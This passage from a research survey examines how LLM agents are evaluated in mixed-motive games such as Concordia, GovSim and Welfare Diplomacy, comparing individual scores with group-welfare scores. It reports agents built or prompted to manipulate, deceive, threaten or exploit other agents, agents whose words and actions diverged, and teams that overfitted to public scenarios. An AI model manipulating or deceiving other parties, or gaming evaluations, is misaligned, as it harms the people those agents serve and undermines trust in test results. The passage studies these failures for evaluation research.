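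One entrant described the contest as a zero-sum environment and designed an agent to manipulate opponents by repeating and altering what they had said. Two other agents tried something like the recognition signals of earlier contests. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed strategy when it found them, and Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself. They finished 23rd and 20th on Elo, respectively, so recognition brought no obvious advantage. In a survey after the contest, some participants complained that Elo scores didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

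The results also reflect the limits of a small model from 2024. It sometimes produced irrelevant text, and entrants reported that their agents said one thing in conversation and then did another. Several teams scored much higher in the development phase than on the hidden scenarios, which may mean they had fitted their agents to the public ones.

### Concordia games in 2026

Later researchers have used the contest's games with stronger models. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a central planner that directs several agents without knowing their preferences. The planner keeps a probability for each preference an agent might have and updates it based on the agent's actions. In the paper's theory, the planner tries to maximise the sum of all agents' rewards.

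Shi and colleagues, though, report the payoff of the players the planner controls instead of social welfare for Pub Coordination and Haggling. They tested nine versions of each game and replaced the conversations with a fixed table of payoffs. In Pub Coordination, their best method came within 1% of a planner given everyone's preferences. In Haggling, it matched the best possible focal payoff in five of the nine versions.

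These results have different consequences for the other players. Friends who want to meet usually benefit when someone predicts their choices correctly. A seller who works out the most a buyer will pay can make a deal that would otherwise fail, or charge almost that much. In the apple example, a seller facing a more careful buyer, who accepts any price below 6 coins, would get the highest focal payoff by charging just under 6, which would leave the buyer with almost no gain.

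Shi and colleagues checked welfare in a version of Pub Coordination with five players, two of them focal. With every language model they tried, central planning raised both the focal payoff and the total for all five players. The same check would reveal little about a price that heavily favors one player in Haggling, because the total is the same at any price the two players agree on.

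## Language-model societies scored as a whole

The Concordia contest ranked language-model agents by their own payoffs. Other tests of language models score the whole group, which usually consists of copies of one model. Like the earlier self-play tests, these tests don't show how the model fares beside agents that behave differently. Two benchmarks added outsiders to find out: GovSim, in which agents share a natural resource, and Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of a board game about war.

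### GovSim's fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim with three games that differ only in their story. Agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

In the fishery, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

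If the lake holds $h$ tons and the agents take $x$, next month's stock is $2(h-x)$. The stock therefore doesn't fall as long as they take no more than half of it. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, so a group that manages it well catches 600 tons in a year, or 120 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues adapted the group measures of the earlier commons studies:

- **Survival time** is the number of months the resource lasts, and **survival rate** is the share of runs that reach month 12.
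- **Gain** is the average catch per agent.
- **Efficiency** is the group's catch as a percentage of 600 tons, with a maximum of 100%.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient.
- **Over-usage** is the percentage of individual catches above the sustainable amount, in effect an equal share of the sustainable harvest.

A 2024 study tested 15 models, and none sustained all three resources in every run. The best, GPT-4o, survived in 53.3% of its runs, with an average gain of 66. Small models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by four months on average.

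### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group could cope with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate was 33.3%, compared with 53.3% for the usual group of five. The average gain was 34.8 instead of 66.0, and equality was 71.7% instead of 94.4%.

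In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others then persuaded it to take less. The averages show that such an arrival often does serious damage, but because they include the newcomer, they don't show whether it profited or how much the original four lost.

The lower equality doesn't settle this, because the newcomer missed three months of fishing. Even if the newcomer had taken an equal share from the fourth month on, equality would have been about 95% if the lake had survived, and lower if it had collapsed early.

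### Two good groups and one careless outsider

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment in the fishery, the easiest of the three games. It also tested newer models and mixed groups. The table shows each group's average over a few runs.

| Group of five | Months survived | Gain | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
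| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 | 99.7% | 0% |
| 5 GPT-4o | 12 | 71.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 95.9 | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 | 84.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24.0 | 68.6% | 60.0% |

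No single measure is enough, even for groups of copies of the same model. The GPT-4o agents kept fish in the lake all year but caught only 59% of what they could have. The GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but their catches were perfectly equal, at 20 tons each.

GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 perform almost identically when every agent in the group runs the same model. When the group included a single GPT-4o-mini agent, the DeepSeek-V3 group still lasted all year, but the GPT-4-turbo group lasted less than four months.

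The outsider overfished in the first month but wasn't hostile, and it usually agreed to take less after the others objected. By then the lake had already shrunk. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, which can sustain a monthly catch of 8 tons per agent. If the group then returns to the old limit of 10 tons each, the stock falls to 60 tons in the third month and 20 in the fourth, when the lake runs out. If everyone takes 8 tons a month from the second month on, the stock returns to 80 each month and the average gain for the year is 100 tons per agent.

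The two mixed groups came close to these two outcomes. The over-usage figures also suggest that the GPT-4-turbo agents failed to cut back enough. The outsider made only a fifth of the catches, but more than two thirds of all catches were too large, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must often have overfished too. As a group of copies, they had achieved a perfect score without ever having to recover from another agent's mistake.

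### When defection harms the defector too

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) placed a deliberately uncooperative agent in a GovSim group of four. The agent followed one of six strategies, such as greed, deception, threats or panic buying. With GPT-5-mini, the survival rate fell from 100% to 20% and the average gain from 120 to 55.1. With GPT-4.1-mini, no group survived all 12 months, and the average gain fell from 120 to 47.7.

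These averages again include the uncooperative agent, but the inequality figures roughly limit how high its return could be. No agent's return can exceed the group's mean by more than the Gini coefficient times the group's total. The GPT-5-mini groups had a mean of 55.1, a total of about 220 and a Gini coefficient of 0.2, so no agent's return could be higher than about 99 (55 + 0.2 × 220). For GPT-4.1-mini, the limit is about 105.

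The uncooperative agent therefore probably earned less on average than the 120 it would have earned by cooperating, although it may have done much better than the other three. Some of the six strategies may have earned more than this average. When defection destroys the resource this quickly, it would lower a focal score too.

### GovSim in 2026

Many recent studies still test groups made up of copies of a single model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with one model per team so that differences in ability don't affect the results. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four copies of a model share an energy reserve. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives four agents unequal power, such as the right to take from the resource first. It concludes that the models' cooperation doesn't carry over from equal to unequal groups,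 but leaves mixtures of models for later work.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the most recent GovSim results covered here. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round and must leave the game if its savings run out. In some runs, the agents could also govern themselves by writing and voting on laws in the form of short computer programs.

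When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75.0% of groups with laws. The difference is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons (p = 0.21). These survival rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, because agents in the original game couldn't starve while the lake still had fish.

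The main measure also leaves some members out. A group can vote to expel a member, and Rehm doesn't count an expulsion as starvation, so a group that expels some of its members can still get full marks. This mattered in the harshest setting, where the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Only one of 40 groups with laws succeeded there. Two changes each raised this to 11 of 40:

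- Models that could reason at length before acting succeeded 11 times, and every one of those groups had removed members.
- Groups that started with a shared reserve of 100 units also succeeded 11 times, and ten of those groups kept all five members.

Both success rates are 27.5%, but the second set of groups would rank far higher if the expelled agents were counted. A score for the whole population therefore needs a rule about members who leave.

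### Why totals fail in Diplomacy

The group's total can rise or fall in GovSim, but it is fixed in standard Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. Players submit their moves at the same time and need one another's support to advance, so they form and break alliances.

The winner scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the game ends in a draw, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, give player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a score of

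$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres, they score 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The seven scores always sum to 1, so their mean is one seventh, or 14.3%. Seven copies of an expert therefore get the same whole-population score as seven copies of a program that moves at random.

Reporting the background return separately adds no information either. With $m$ focal agents, $mF + (7-m)B = 1$, so the focal mean $F$ determines the background mean $B$.

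Researchers have tested one new Diplomacy agent among six old ones, as in Melting Pot's visitor mode, and then one old agent among six new ones, as in its resident mode. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, compared their agents with DipNet, which had learned to imitate moves from about 150,000 human games. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages.

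Their agents clearly outperformed DipNet in these games. The focal mean makes such a result hard to see in the second test because the focal agents are the majority. Even if six new agents held a lone DipNet to zero, they would average only 16.7% each, compared with 14.3% if all seven players scored equally.

The two tests can also give different results. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent called DORA entirely by self-play. Six DORAs easily beat a single agent trained on human data, but a lone DORA among six such agents did poorly. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplomacy has several stable ways of playing, and that self-play can settle on one that doesn't fit how humans play.

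A later tournament with human players supported this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, though strong as a resident population, did relatively poorly as a visitor in this tournament. Agents whose training kept them close to human play did better.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that all seven players could do well together. They made three changes:

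1. After each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of its military units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to maximise its own welfare points, and nobody wins outright.

A player with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, and 4 points if it has one. If the players occupy all 34 centres and disband every unit, together they earn 34 points a year, but a player without units can't defend its centres.

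Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and each condition had five games. In self-play, they scored each group by its Nash welfare in points per year, which can't exceed 34/7, or about 4.9.

GPT-4 scored highest of the models. It and Claude 2 did better than players who moved at random, while many of the other models did no better than random or did worse. A simple program that divided the map and disarmed after the first year scored much higher than any of the models.

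Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game, players can disarm early and still have no reason to attack, provided the others would rearm and seize an attacker's centres. Waiting until the last winter to disarm is easier to enforce, but it earns points only once. A high self-play score could therefore come from players who deter attacks or from players who have never faced one.

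### Adding exploiters

To tell these apart, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters, which played in three stages:

1. The exploiter played like the ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed.
2. It then switched to a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for standard Diplomacy, and attacked.
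3. When an exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 so that it could disarm and collect points.

A single exploiter could profit from the others. The language models disarmed beside plainly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a joint defence and kept describing the attackers as peaceful. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous".

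A group of only exploiters had lower Nash welfare than a group of ordinary GPT-4 agents, so the self-play score ranks the cooperative agents first. In the mixed games, however, a cooperative agent can gain by becoming an exploiter, which an evaluator could not learn from the self-play score alone.

The exploitability score measures how much more an exploiter earns than the same player would have earned in self-play. With two exploiters, it uses the smaller of their two gains. The score leaves out the victims' losses. A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. It assumes that seven players each earn 4 points a year in self-play and that attacks leave the total at 28.

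| | Each exploiter's return | Exploitability score | Each victim's return | Each victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exploiter | 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Two exploiters | 7 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The score falls even though each victim loses more. Something similar may have happened in the real games, where two exploiters captured more of the map than one but scored lower because they had to share it. The victims' average return would have shown whether they were worse off.

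The score also depends on the exploiter's skill. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this was much less effective than using the trained policy. A low score may therefore mean only that the exploiter was weak. The estimates are also uncertain because the researchers played only one game with each set of exploiters.

### Individual payoffs and group welfare together

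Few of the newer benchmarks report individual and group outcomes side by side. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, and scored behaviour, reasoning and communication separately. In the public-goods game, GPT-5 pro scored 91 for behaviour, 93 for reasoning and 77 for communication. Separate scores can reveal an agent that cooperates while privately planning to take advantage of its partners. But the behaviour score can combine an agent's payoff with how often it cooperates, so it doesn't show who gained at whose expense.

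Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closer. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas and turn them into code. They requested strategies that served the group in half of the prompts and selfish ones in the other half. They then measured total welfare in groups with every proportion of the two, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

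In the public-goods game, the welfare of groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies dropped to about 40%. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperated more often. A test with only group-minded strategies would not have shown this difference.

Willis and colleagues then used individual payoffs to study which strategies would spread. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran one of the strategies. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more than they did. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying.

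| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The public-goods payoffs help explain the effect of group size. A player who contributes 1 point adds 2 points to a pot that everyone shares equally, so the group gains a point overall. In a group of four, the contributor gets back half a point, for a net loss of half a point. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only 1/32 of a point and loses almost the whole contribution. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance, so a few consist entirely of cooperators, and others then copy their strategy because it earned high payoffs.

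The simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs and can switch assistants freely, so Willis and colleagues treat it as a guide to risks, not a forecast. In one-off tests with outsiders, such as those in GovSim and Welfare Diplomacy, the researchers decided how many defectors to add. In this simulation, the number of selfish assistants grew because they earned more than the group-minded ones beside them, even as the total payoff for everyone fell.
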